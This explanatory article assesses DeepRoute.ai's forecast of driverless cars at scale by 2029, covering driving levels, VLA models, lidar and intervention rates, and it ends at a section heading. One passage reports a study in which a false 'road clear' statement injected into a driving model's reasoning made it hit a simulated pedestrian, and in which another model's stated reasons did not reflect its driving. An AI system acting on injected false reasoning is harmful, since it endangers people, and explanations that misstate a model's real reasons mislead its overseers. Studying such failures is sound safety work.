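# DeepRoute.ai's forecast of driverless cars at scale within three years

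## What did DeepRoute.ai's vice president forecast, and what do the words mean?

DeepRoute.ai is a Chinese company, based in Shenzhen, that develops software that steers, brakes and accelerates cars. Its main product is driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise by watching the road, and the driver remains responsible. In 2026 it also began running robotaxis, which carry paying passengers while a computer drives. On 2 December 2026 its vice president, Liu Xuan, forecast that driverless vehicles will operate at large scale within three years, that is, by December 2029. "Driverless" here means that no human in the vehicle is responsible for watching the road or taking over.

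### The statement

Liu spoke in Macau at a technology conference run by the American business magazine Fortune. The public record of the forecast is an article published in the magazine two days later, *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* (Ang, 2026). Ang paraphrases the three-year figure but directly quotes Liu as saying that the technology is "mature enough", that the company still needs to "accumulate more data in order to overcome some of the long-tail problems", and that "the overall approach is feasible for solving full driverless."

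The three-year date is a paraphrase, so it doesn't show whether Liu said "within three years" flatly, gave a range, or had only China in mind. The quoted words about timing are vaguer. Liu expects to open a robotaxi service to the public in Shenzhen "very soon", and thinks that cars with only cameras will "eventually" manage without a driver.

The condition about data matters as much as the date. Engineers use "long tail" for the many kinds of traffic situation that are each rare but together occur often, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. A driver-assistance system can leave these to the driver, but a driverless car has to handle them itself. A system that can't yet handle some of them may therefore be mature enough for supervised driving but not for the driverless kind Liu was forecasting. Liu probably meant that the design is settled and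 the remaining work is to train it on more examples. That claim about how the software learns could be wrong even if everything Liu said about the present system is right.

According to Booth (2025), in *DVN Interview with DeepRoute.Ai*, Liu earned a doctorate in big data at the National University of Singapore and worked as a senior engineer at Google. Liu then became a core engineer in the American self-driving unit of Baidu, the Chinese internet company, and a main contributor to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving project. This is good preparation for judging software, but less obviously for judging the permits, fleets and costs on which the forecast date also depends.

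### The company behind the forecast

DeepRoute.ai is for now mainly a supplier to carmakers, although Fortune's headline calls it a "robotaxi firm", a description that was fair in 2021 and may become so again. Liu told Booth in November 2025 that the company's system was primarily for "L2+", the trade's name for advanced driver assistance, and included urban NOA ("navigate on autopilot"). With urban NOA, the car follows a route through city streets, including turns, traffic lights and lane changes, under the driver's supervision. The description had changed little by October 2026, when the Dutch map company TomTom announced joint work with DeepRoute.ai and described the functions involved as L2+ and L2++.

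Maxwell Zhou, who had also worked at Baidu, founded the company in 2019. It started with robotaxis. Gasgoo's *Robotaxi in 2026* (2026), a survey of the industry, dates its first pilot service, in Shenzhen, to 2021, and the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported on a later fleet of 30 converted SAIC SUVs for the city. Then investors and companies lost confidence in robotaxis, and DeepRoute.ai, like its larger rival Momenta, turned to selling driver assistance to carmakers while it gathered data. According to KrASIA's *China's assisted driving race narrows to three*, the company went from no mass-produced cars to more than ten models in 14 months.

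DeepRoute.ai's customers include Great Wall Motor, Leapmotor, Dongfeng Motor and the small-car brand smart. Cheng calls the first two its core clients in *Autonomous driving firms race to list before the window narrows*. DeepRoute.ai held 24 percent of the market among independent suppliers of urban NOA in China in 2025, second only to Momenta, according to 车东西's *2026高通汽车峰会* (2026), a report on a conference of the chipmaker Qualcomm at which Liu spoke.

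DeepRoute.ai put the number of cars with its system at about 150,000 in October 2025, 300,000 in April 2026 and more than 600,000 by the time of Liu's talk. These are the company's own counts, and they are not always consistent. For the turn of the year, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported 200,000 cars and the trade site Just Auto about 250,000. The number has clearly grown fast, though, and a supplier that doubles its installed base in eight months has carmakers' confidence in its driver assistance.

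DeepRoute.ai's return to robotaxis is recent, and details are scarce. In *DeepRoute.ai to Launch Robotaxi Operations Using Consumer-Grade Production Vehicles*, DeepRoute.ai (2025) promised to start by the end of 2025, using ordinary production cars and the same core technology that private buyers get. Two weeks later, Liu told Booth that the company was still talking to carmakers and local governments and had not decided exactly how to proceed. The service began in three Chinese cities in 2026. Ang names only Shanghai and does not say whether Shenzhen, where the public cannot yet book a ride, is another. The company is also discussing Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan.

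Neither Ang nor the company's release on the launch specifies whether these robotaxis carry safety operators, employees who sit in the car and can take over. A robotaxi with an operator aboard is a test or an early service and does not meet the definition of driverless. DeepRoute.ai's robotaxis should therefore not be counted as driverless without evidence that their front seats are empty.

The company has a good deal to gain if people believe the forecast. It has raised more than $700 million in six rounds. In November 2024, its largest shareholder was the Chinese technology group Alibaba, with 17.2 percent. That month, a firm linked to Great Wall Motor took 7 percent as part of a $100 million investment (TechNode, 2024), so Great Wall is an owner as well as a customer. Bamboo Works' *DeepRoute.ai raises $100 million from Great Wall Motor* puts the company's value in 2021 at over $1 billion.

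DeepRoute.ai plans to raise its next money on the stock market. It filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in late 2025 and, according to Cheng, hoped to complete it before the end of 2026. Just Auto, citing a Bloomberg report, says the company sought several hundred million dollars and had not fixed a date. Cheng also says that a supplier in this position needs to offer investors more than better driving software, because rival systems have become so alike that investors no longer pay a premium for it. They regard automated driving as a fairly safe business with limited upside. GMT Eight's *Racing For Hong Kong IPO Window* (2026) likewise concludes that selling only driving systems limits a company's valuation. Driverless cars within three years would remove that limit for DeepRoute.ai.

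The forecast by itself is weak evidence that driverless cars are close, because Liu risks little by giving an early date and the company could benefit a lot. A forecaster with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and talk of robotaxis doesn't always please investors. GMT Eight notes that Pony.ai and WeRide, two Chinese robotaxi companies, both opened below their issue prices when they listed in Hong Kong in November 2025.

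### Who is driving

Companies and city governments use "driverless" loosely. In August 2025, for example, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Driverless robotaxi now connects Disney Resort and Pudong airport* (2025) announced a new "driverless" service but said that a safety operator sits in the driver's seat because part of the route runs on highways. Engineers use a more precise scale published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. It rates systems from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving they do and who must take over when they fail.

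At Level 0, the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but the human drives. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 5 system can drive on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. The argument about Liu's forecast concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch at all times. Urban NOA is an example, however capable it looks. Zhang (2026), in *Major NOA Supplier Momenta Files for Hong Kong IPO*, also describes Momenta's version as a Level 2 product. "L2+" and "L2++" are sales terms for better Level 2 systems, and the driver has the same responsibility when using them.

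At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. iChongqing's *China's Robotaxi Sector Advances Commercialization as Key Players Hit New Milestones* (2026) notes that the Deepal SL03, an electric saloon from Changan, is one of the few Level 3 cars that Chinese law allows on the road. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved it and one other model for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. DeepRoute.ai has been working on Level 3 with a large carmaker that it has not named. Even if that work succeeds, the cars would still need someone ready to drive.

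A Level 4 system does not need a person for this. It drives within approved limits and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Pony.ai's robotaxis in Shanghai are an example. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025), the public has been able to order driverless rides in parts of the Pudong district since 1 August 2025, at fares close to those of an ordinary taxi.

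The approved limits are the system's operating area, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which a driverless system has permission (technically called its "operational design domain"). This area can be much smaller than the city where the system operates. By the end of 2025 Shanghai had opened 5,239 kilometres of road to automated-driving tests. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) reports that these roads covered about a third of the city's area. Pony.ai's first commercial service there covered only designated parts of two neighbourhoods, Jinqiao and Huamu. "Robotaxis in three cities" could therefore mean a service covering all of three cities or only a few dozen streets.

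Companies usually start with a safety operator in the car and remove the operator later, after more testing and a new permit. In Singapore, WeRide and the ride-hailing company Grab opened a service to the public in 2026 with an operator in every car, Digitimes reported. CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that grew out of the carmaker Geely, began testing cars with no operator aboard on public roads in Hangzhou on 27 July 2026. These cars accept ride requests only from designated stations, according to *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (Monika, 2026).

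A driverless car can still rely on people outside it. *China's Robotaxi Market*, by the consultancy ChoZan, lists remote assistance among the things that a driverless robotaxi depends on. Remote staff advise or direct a car that cannot decide what to do, for example by telling it which side of a fallen tree to pass on. A car with such help still counts as driverless because nobody in it is responsible for the driving, but a service that needs one assistant for every two cars is a very different achievement from one that needs one for every hundred.

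### Why 600,000 assisted cars are not driverless cars

The 600,000 cars with DeepRoute.ai's software use a Level 2 system and have a licensed driver behind the wheel. They show that the company can fit its software to many models and deliver it in volume. They also supply driving data, which is why Liu can speak of overcoming the long tail by collecting more. They do not show how well the software would drive without a human, because a human is supposed to step in whenever it errs badly.

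A system that meets DeepRoute.ai's own target for 2026 would still be far from able to drive without a person. 车东西 reports that the company aimed for an average of more than 1,000 kilometres between critical interventions, when a human must take over to avoid danger. A private owner who drives 30 kilometres a day would have to take over about once a month. A robotaxi that covers 300 kilometres a day would need an intervention every three or four days, with nobody at the wheel to make it. The comparison is rough, since a robotaxi stays on roads its operator has chosen and tested, and not every missed intervention would end in a crash.

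The figure of 600,000 counts cars that have the system, whether or not they drive themselves under supervision on a given day. Another of the company's goals for 2026 was to raise the share of owners who use the system frequently above 50 percent, so when it set that goal, half or more of owners did not use it frequently.

The same software may in time serve both purposes, and DeepRoute.ai has based its robotaxi plans on that hope. But *中国无人驾驶出租车上路* (王, 谢 and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study of Chinese robotaxis, argues that Level 2 companies still face significant barriers to running Level 4 services at scale.

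### What would count as "at scale"

Ang does not define "at large scale", so people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. The three interpretations below are this reference's, not Liu's, and each applies at the end of December 2029.

1. The fleet reading: 100,000 driverless passenger vehicles are in service worldwide.
2. The trip reading: driverless vehicles carry a tenth of all taxi and ride-hailing trips in China's large cities.
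3. The private-car reading: carmakers sell driverless private cars in the hundreds of thousands a year.

The fleet reading is the most generous to Liu because it requires only a certain number of vehicles, wherever they are. According to Gasgoo, Goldman Sachs expected China's robotaxi fleet to reach 14,000 in 2026, the year Liu spoke. The yardstick is about seven times that. It excludes robotaxis with a safety operator, as well as driverless delivery vans, which already number in the tens of thousands in China but carry no people.

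Most travellers might hardly notice a fleet of that size, which would come to 2,000 cars per city if spread evenly over fifty cities. The trip reading instead requires driverless cars to have become an ordinary way to get around, at least in the country where DeepRoute.ai does most of its business. This is harder to meet, because the cars must attract passengers and operating areas must grow to cover the places where people want to go.

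The private-car reading is closest to the company's business. Liu told the audience in Macau that automated driving at scale requires a cheap and safe system, and gave this as the reason for working with carmakers. DeepRoute.ai also already passes the threshold with driver assistance, having added about 350,000 cars in the eleven months before the talk if Just Auto's figure for the end of 2025 is right. But a private car has to go where its owner goes. Chen Yuhang, head of Yihang Intelligence, a competitor moving into robotaxis, told the reporter 杨 (2026), in *物理AI元年*, that driverless cars that work everywhere are still a long way off because a very small number of long-tail problems are hard to solve, whereas a robotaxi has to work in only one city or part of one. Chen was promoting a new robotaxi at the time and had reason to favour the local version, but the difference in difficulty is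 real. Selling many Level 3 cars would not get around it, because their drivers must still be ready to take the wheel.

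## How does DeepRoute.ai's system drive, and does it need lidar?

The "overall approach" that Liu called feasible uses one large neural network to drive the car, with a form of reasoning built in. Cameras supply most of its information, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, is an extra. Almost everything known about the network comes from DeepRoute.ai itself, but other groups have tested similar designs in simulators, and their results give some idea of which parts of the approach are well supported.

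### Three ways to brake for a delivery rider

Liu told Booth that driving software has gone through three generations. The differences show when, for example, a car is doing 50 km/h along a city street and a delivery rider on a scooter, hidden behind a bus at the kerb ahead, is about to pull out.

If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, it needs about 19 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it needs less than 9. Slowing down before the rider appears therefore helps far more than reacting a little faster afterwards.

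The first generation is modular, with separate programs that each do part of the job. Perception turns camera images and lidar points into a list of objects, such as "bus, stationary, 25 metres ahead". Once enough of the rider is in view, it adds a two-wheeler to the list, with a position and a speed. Prediction extends the rider's path by a few seconds and finds that it crosses the car's lane. Planning then uses rules that engineers have written to choose a new path and speed, and a controller works the brakes.

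If the car brakes too late, engineers can check whether perception missed the rider, the prediction was wrong or the rule was bad. But each program passes on only what its output format can represent. If only a front wheel shows at the corner of the bus, perception may not report a rider, and then the planner receives no information about the rider. Liu calls this information loss. Engineers also need more and more rules, because a rule about parked buses doesn't cover vans, skips or hedges.

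An end-to-end model replaces all of this with one network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, adjusting it until its paths resemble the human ones. The wheel at the corner of the bus can affect the braking without a program labeling it first. If the drivers in the recordings tended to slow down beside buses, the network can learn to do the same without a rule. Liu says such models drive better in complicated city traffic. But when something goes wrong, engineers no longer have a simple list of objects and rules to consult.

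A network that learns by imitation can also do well in training by just keeping its current speed, because in ordinary traffic a car's present speed is a very good guide to its speed a few seconds later. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an openly published driving model, describes how this makes the car brake too late when the vehicle in front slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. *AutoE2E* (2026) gives an example involving steering. In a first simulator trial, an early version of that model got through five scenes without a collision but left the road in four of them, within about four seconds of taking control, because the record of its own recent turning fed back into its steering.

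Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, studied a problem similar to the one in the bus scene. Researchers often train a network in a simulator to copy a "teacher" program that knows where everything is. When the teacher brakes for a rider the network's cameras can't see, the network can't connect the braking to its cause. The team limited the teacher to what the cameras could see and made it more cautious where the view was poor. With the same network and amount of data, the driving score on long simulated routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100.

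One remedy is to let the model drive in a simulator and then correct it in the situations its own mistakes create. *Lao Siji* (2026) applied five rounds of this to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and raised its simulator score by 0.142, mostly in the first two rounds. The researchers did not test whether this method can teach a model to brake, which is what the rider needs.

DeepRoute.ai's current design, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, belongs to the third generation. The company unveiled it in August 2025 as part of its DeepRoute IO 2.0 platform, according to ChinaEVHome's *DeepRoute IO 2.0 Debuts with VLA Model* (2025). The vision part converts images into internal codes, the language model combines these with what it has learned from text and other data, and the action part produces a driving path.

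Near the bus, such a model could infer that someone may be behind it and slow down before anyone appears. Liu claims this advantage, which he calls better defensive driving. He adds that VLA models handle unusual obstacles better, can use memory, and are easier to debug because engineers can inspect their reasoning. An end-to-end model can also learn to slow down beside buses if it is trained on enough examples, but a language model may already have learned the general idea that large vehicles hide people.

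The extra step takes time and computing power, and not every company that uses the name "VLA" keeps it. The Chinese carmaker XPeng says its second-generation VLA goes from images to actions without translating anything into language. XPENG (2026) puts the response time at under 80 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.1 metres in 80 milliseconds. The faster response leaves more time to brake for the rider, but XPeng gives up the written explanation that Liu counts as an advantage.

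### Does the reasoning improve the driving?

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's planned path with the one a human driver took, and the model controls nothing. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Closed-loop tests are better evidence of how a driverless car would perform.

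*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, provides the most direct closed-loop comparison. It introduced a VLA that writes down the causes of each decision, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same data to output only a path. Both drove 75 difficult 20-second scenes in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, which reconstructs real streets from recordings.

The model with reasoning left the road in 11 percent of scenes, against 17 percent for the baseline. Its overall score, the average distance in kilometres between going off the road or coming too close to another road user, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. But close encounters fell only from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of less than one of the 75 scenes. When the researchers left out encounters that were not the car's fault, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.86. So the reasoning seems to have helped the car stay on the road, but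 the test was too small to show whether it also helped the car avoid other road users. The other traffic in the test replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car.

NVIDIA promotes VLA models and has worked with DeepRoute.ai for years, so it is not a neutral judge. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) presents another vision-language driving model and compares it with NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 1.5 in its own AlpaSim test. Alpamayo did better, with an at-fault score of 0.45 against Qwen-Drive's 0.37. Each model had an at-fault close encounter in 11 percent of scenes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples, had halved how often Qwen-Drive left the road, but the car also made less progress along its route.

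Models without language have since caught up. KE:SAI's model takes in the front camera's images, the car's speed and sometimes a few points on the route. It has 68 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while the Alpamayo models have about 150 times as many. KE:SAI trained its model in under a day and reports that it beats Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

There was a similar result on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the older simulator CARLA. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites the VLA model SimLingo, with a leading score of 85.94 out of 100, as evidence that reasoning in language can improve planning. In the same month, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues reported 91.6 for a model that uses cameras but no language. Their model had a wider view and better training data than SimLingo, so the comparison doesn't isolate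 the effect of language, but it does show that a model can score well above SimLingo without it. Several of these researchers also belong to KE:SAI, so the two results are less independent than they look.

Liu's claim that a VLA is not a black box can be tested separately, by changing the reasoning and seeing how the driving changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber in *VLADriveBench*. They first tested ORION, a VLA whose stated reasons usually matched its driving. When they fed it a piece of its own reasoning that had led it to brake, it planned to travel 0.44 metres less over the next three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Anyone who had read ORION's explanations to find out why it braked would have been misled.

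In Alpamayo 1.5 the reasoning did control the driving, which created a separate danger. The team placed a pedestrian near the kerb and added the false statement that the road was clear to the model's reasoning. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but it always stopped when the statement was left out. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, and in none when a stopped car filled the lane. The car followed the false reasoning when the obstacle was small or at the edge of the view, as a rider coming out from behind a bus is at first. The simulated images differed from those Alpamayo had trained on, so the researchers regard the size of the effect as an upper limit.

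Some engineers have responded by adding a safeguard from the older designs. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry in an AlpaSim competition, combines a VLA with a separate emergency brake and an ordinary object detector. No one outside DeepRoute.ai knows whether its system's reasoning behaves more like ORION's or Alpamayo's. The field also lacks a standard way to find out because, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), no single benchmark tests the quality of the reasoning and the safety of the driving together.

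The VLA is therefore a reasonable bet, but the evidence doesn't show that driverless cars need to reason in language, or that a system that can is close to driving without a human driver.

### The 40-billion-parameter model

In March 2026 DeepRoute.ai presented a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 40 billion parameters at an NVIDIA conference. The company calls it a foundation model, meaning one large model that serves many purposes. The company's release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), describes what the model is for but contains no benchmark scores, so the benefits described here are the company's claims.

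The main reason for such a large model is what Maxwell Zhou, the chief executive, calls the "seesaw effect". In Gasgoo's *DeepRoute.ai CEO Zhou Guang* (2026), which uses his Chinese name, Zhou says the performance of small models varies widely from one kind of scene to another. The name suggests that fixing one problem makes another worse. A small network trained to slow down beside parked buses might start hesitating beside every parked van. A larger network has more capacity to learn the difference. At another event, reported in Internet Info Agency's *DeepRoute.ai CEO Zhou Guang* (2026), Zhou said small models are good at reflexes and large ones at understanding a scene as a whole.

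The argument is plausible, but there are good counterexamples. KrASIA's *China’s automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving* reports that Momenta and the chip company Horizon Robotics have done well with end-to-end models, while some carmakers that advertise their large models have fallen behind in actual driving. KrASIA argues that driving depends mainly on judging space, where reasoning in language helps little and may use up computing power that perception needs.

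DeepRoute.ai's model has three roles, which the company calls driver, analyst and critic. As driver, the model produces the car's movements. As analyst, it searches recordings for near misses and rare events, identifies their causes and writes explanations that serve as training labels. As critic, it scores possible paths for safety, comfort and similarity to human driving.

The critic fills a gap in imitation learning. Suppose a car passes the bus at 50 km/h and no rider comes out. On the recording this looks like good driving, so a network that only imitates will copy it, but a critic can mark it as dangerous. Ruan Chong, the chief scientist, who previously led research and development at the AI company DeepSeek, described the critic in these terms at the Beijing motor show in April 2026. BCCCI's *From DeepSeek to DeepRoute* (2026), an admiring account of the event, quotes Ruan as saying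 that small models could learn only from good examples.

Other companies have had the same idea. NVIDIA recommends using its large driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as a teacher for other models, a critic in evaluations and a source of training data. This makes DeepRoute.ai's plan more technically credible, but less of an advantage over competitors.

The analyst and critic also help automate the training cycle, which DeepRoute.ai says now takes about 12 hours, its most quoted figure. When people collected recordings, reviewed and labeled them, and retrained the model, each round took more than five days. If the 12-hour figure is right, the company's engineers can try about ten changes in the time they once needed for one.

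The figure measures speed, not how much the driving improves with each round. Letting one model drive, choose its own training examples and grade the results is also risky. If the model doesn't recognise that a parked bus may hide a rider, it may drive past too fast as driver, overlook the recording as analyst and approve the path as critic. Records of when human drivers intervened offer some protection, because they come from outside the model. But human drivers still need to intervene often. In *Aiming to Become the AI Infrastructure of the Physical World* (2026), Zhou said current systems travel tens of kilometres in cities between critical interventions.

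A model of this size is also hard to run in a car. At one byte per parameter, 40 billion parameters take up 40 gigabytes of memory, and the car's computer has to run the model repeatedly while driving. Ruan acknowledged the problem and suggested waiting for better chips or using the large model to train a small one, which is called distillation.

Distillation gives the small model more to learn from than recordings alone. A recording of the bus scene shows only the path the driver took. The large model can supply several sensible paths and rate each one, and the small model is trained to reproduce those paths and ratings. Engineers can also train it to reproduce the large model's internal codes. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists both methods among the uses of NVIDIA's model. Some ability may be lost, likely in rare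 situations, because the small model has less capacity and sees few examples of them.

DeepRoute.ai's releases don't give the size of the model in its cars, but XPeng's figures give an idea of the reduction. According to KrASIA, XPeng planned to distil a model with at least 72 billion parameters into one with about seven billion for its cars. Gasgoo reports that DeepRoute.ai's system runs on computers rated from 100 to more than 1,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), so the cheaper cars probably run a much smaller model than the more expensive ones. The system in a customer's car should be judged by how it drives, because the 40 billion parameters belong to the larger model used to train the in-car one.

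### Driving without high-definition maps

DeepRoute.ai's system does not use high-definition maps, which record lane edges, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights to within centimetres. Many earlier self-driving systems relied on them. Liu told Booth that the company avoids these maps because they are expensive, need frequent updates, cover only part of China, and raise legal problems when it moves into new regions and countries.

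A car without such a map has to work out the lanes from its sensors as it drives. It has no record of the pedestrian crossing hidden behind the parked bus. But an old map can't mislead it when roadworks have moved the lanes. Neither kind of car can learn about the rider from a map.

A "map-free" car can still use a map. In October 2026 DeepRoute.ai and TomTom showed a test car in Paris that combines DeepRoute.ai's software with TomTom's location data. Van der Ceelen (2026), in *TomTom partners with DeepRoute.ai on self-driving cars*, lists maps, route planning and live traffic information among TomTom's products, and says TomTom's data should help the system on unfamiliar roads and adapt it to local conditions abroad.

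Driving without high-definition maps matters most for private cars, because their owners may drive anywhere. A robotaxi company can survey the few hundred or thousand kilometres of road in its operating area and spread the cost over many trips. Map-free driving mainly helps it expand to new cities faster.

### How cameras and lidar measure distance

A camera records how bright the light from each direction is, and what colour. It doesn't record how far the light has travelled, so software has to infer distance from clues. One is apparent size:

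distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

In the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a child who is 1.2 metres tall and 40 metres away is 60 pixels high. If the software judges distance from height alone and mistakes the child for an adult of 1.7 metres, it will put the distance at about 57 metres. Modern networks also compare the views of several cameras and track how objects shift from one image to the next. In *Foundation4D* (2026), for instance, Qunjie Zhou describes a network that combines images from several cameras over time to estimate distances, find objects and work out which parts of the surrounding space are occupied.

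Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A lidar echo from 40 metres away returns after about 267 billionths of a second. Lidar can measure the distance to an object without identifying it, which makes it especially useful for strange objects that weren't in a network's training data. But it produces a scatter of points that thins out with distance, and it can't tell a red traffic light from a green one. Lidar can't see through the bus either, so it has an advantage only once part of the rider comes into view.

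Cameras and lidar have different weaknesses. Low sun can wash out part of a camera image and hide whatever is there. Lidar supplies its own light and filters out most of the rest, so it loses some range but keeps working. In darkness a camera depends on street lamps and headlights, while lidar works about as well as it does by day. In rain, drops on the lens blur the camera image, and drops in the air weaken the laser pulse or send back false echoes. Fog impairs both sensors because it scatters both ordinary light and laser light. Radar uses much longer waves, so it gets through fog far better, but it gives a coarser picture.

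Liu told Booth, without giving measurements, that lidar helps in low light and "other poor weather conditions". The claim about low light is well founded. Whether lidar helps in bad weather depends on the type of weather, and in thick fog a car would gain more from radar or from slowing down.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of sensors in the CARLA simulator, training the same kind of network three times with each of four sets of sensors and averaging the results. "Clean routes" are those the car finished without breaking a rule or hitting anything.

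| Sensors | Short routes: score out of 100 | Short routes: clean routes | Long routes: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 |

Adding lidar to cameras cut the share of short routes with a failure from 20.5 to 14.4 percent. Radar did almost as well, and using both brought no clear further gain. The benefit seems to come from having a second sensor that measures distance directly, whether lidar or radar. The results on long routes are less certain because the score with cameras and lidar varied by about seven points between training runs.

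Simulators are poorly suited to studying wet lenses and real fog, so the test is probably weak evidence about the conditions in which the sensors differ most. It also doesn't show how a much larger camera-only network would perform. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only planner that rivals leading multi-sensor models, so the size of the advantage from using more sensors also depends on the network.

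### Do driverless cars need lidar?

In November 2025 Liu told Booth that lidar was "critical in complex urban scenarios" and remained "a key safety layer". In December 2026 he told the audience in Macau that lidar was "optional" in DeepRoute.ai's system and that cameras alone would eventually be enough. In the same talk, according to Ang, he said the company was keeping lidar for now because safety still required it.

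These statements can be reconciled. Lidar is "optional" across the product range, since ChinaEVHome reported in August 2025 that DeepRoute IO 2.0 came in versions with and without it. A carmaker can leave lidar out of a driver-assistance system because the driver is there as a backup. Liu's comments about safety fit cars without a driver. He sounded more confident about cameras in 2026, but he put no date on "eventually", and the three-year forecast doesn't depend on it.

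XPeng and Tesla have instead chosen to do without lidar. XPeng's first mass-produced robotaxi, which left the factory in May 2026, has neither lidar nor high-definition maps. Four of the company's own chips give it a combined 3,000 TOPS of computing power. XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, argues that enough computing power, a large model and closely packed sensors can replace lidar. Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?* (2026) reports his condition that the model must perform well in darkness and extreme weather.

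The case for using cameras alone is serious. Human drivers manage with their eyes, roads and signs are designed for sight, and a company with one kind of sensor can put all its effort into one stream of data. Chinese regulators don't insist on lidar. Of the first two models they approved for Level 3 trials, the Arcfox Alpha S has several lidars and the Deepal SL03 has none. But a Level 3 car still has a person ready to take over, as does a Tesla running the supervised system that Tesla released in China in May 2026.

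XPeng's robotaxi will provide a better test. The company's chairman said in January 2026 that it would soon start tests on public roads, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026). In May, XPeng said it aimed to remove the safety operator by early 2027. Success over a large distance, at night and in bad weather, would be strong evidence that Liu's "eventually" is near.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and Pony.ai fit their cars with cameras, lidar and radar, arguing that the sensors back each other up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras miss one rider in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss only one rider in ten million. In reality the failures are partly related, since fog affects both sensors and a bus can hide a rider from both, so the gain is smaller. It is still valuable in a car with no driver, where a missed rider may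 have no other protection.

Other Chinese robotaxi companies are also choosing lidar for their next vehicles. In March 2026 the lidar maker RoboSense (2026) announced that it would supply the next robotaxis of Apollo Go, Baidu's ride-hailing service. A second RoboSense release (2026) covers WeRide's GXR, with 2,000 vehicles planned. Lidar is also becoming more common in private cars as prices fall. Gasgoo found it in 21 percent of the electric and plug-in hybrid passenger cars sold in China in 2025.

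For now the evidence favours keeping lidar, or at least some second sensor that measures distance directly, in any car without a driver. This isn't a big obstacle for robotaxi fleets, because their operators can choose the equipment, but it matters more for private cars. DeepRoute.ai's count of 600,000 cars doesn't separate those with lidar from those without, and by Liu's own account a software update can't yet turn the ones without it into safe driverless cars.

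## Can a driver-assistance system become a driverless one?

Better sensors alone would not make DeepRoute.ai's cars driverless, because the software still needs human help too often. The company tracks the average distance between critical interventions (MPCI, or "miles per critical intervention", though it reports kilometres). In April 2026 its system averaged only tens of kilometres between interventions in cities. A driverless car needs between a hundred and ten thousand times that distance, depending on how many of those interventions prevented a crash. It also needs backup hardware that an assisted car can do without. Tesla has nevertheless gone from driver assistance to driverless rides, but only on a small scale and after more than five years.

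### From 50 kilometres to 500,000

The April figure comes from *DeepRoute.ai CEO Maxwell Zhou* (2026), the company's release from the Beijing motor show. It puts urban MPCI "in the tens of kilometers" and sets a target of more than 1,000 km by the end of the year. Zhou repeated the target in June, according to Sina's *小模型“已死”，物理AI当立？* (2026), but gave no new measurement. Ang's account of Liu's December talk doesn't contain one either, so with a few weeks of 2026 left, there is no public sign of whether the company will reach the target.

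DeepRoute.ai uses MPCI to mean the distance between interventions, but Sina and the car-news site news18a both explain it as the number of interventions per thousand kilometres. On that definition, a score of 1,000 would mean a takeover every kilometre, and a higher score would be worse.

"Tens of kilometres" could mean 20 or 90. If we assume 50, the company has to improve twentyfold to reach its own target of 1,000 km. The distance people drive between crashes is a natural next yardstick. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and the police record roughly six million crashes, most of them involving two vehicles, so the average American driver covers about 500,000 km between police-recorded crashes. Getting from 1,000 km to 500,000 km takes a further factor of 500, or about nine doublings.

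| Average distance between critical interventions | One robotaxi driving 300 km a day | 1,000 such robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 6 a day | 6,000 a day |
| 1,000 km | 1 every 3 days | 300 a day |
| 500,000 km | 1 every 4½ years | 4 a week |

Liu's forecast requires slower progress than DeepRoute.ai has promised for 2026, even though the distances involved are large. To hit that year's target, the company would have to double its MPCI about every two months between April and December. If it does, it would then need to double MPCI only about every four months for nine more doublings by the end of 2029. The later doublings are probably harder, though, because engineers tend to fix the common faults first and are left with the rare ones.

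### An intervention is not a crash

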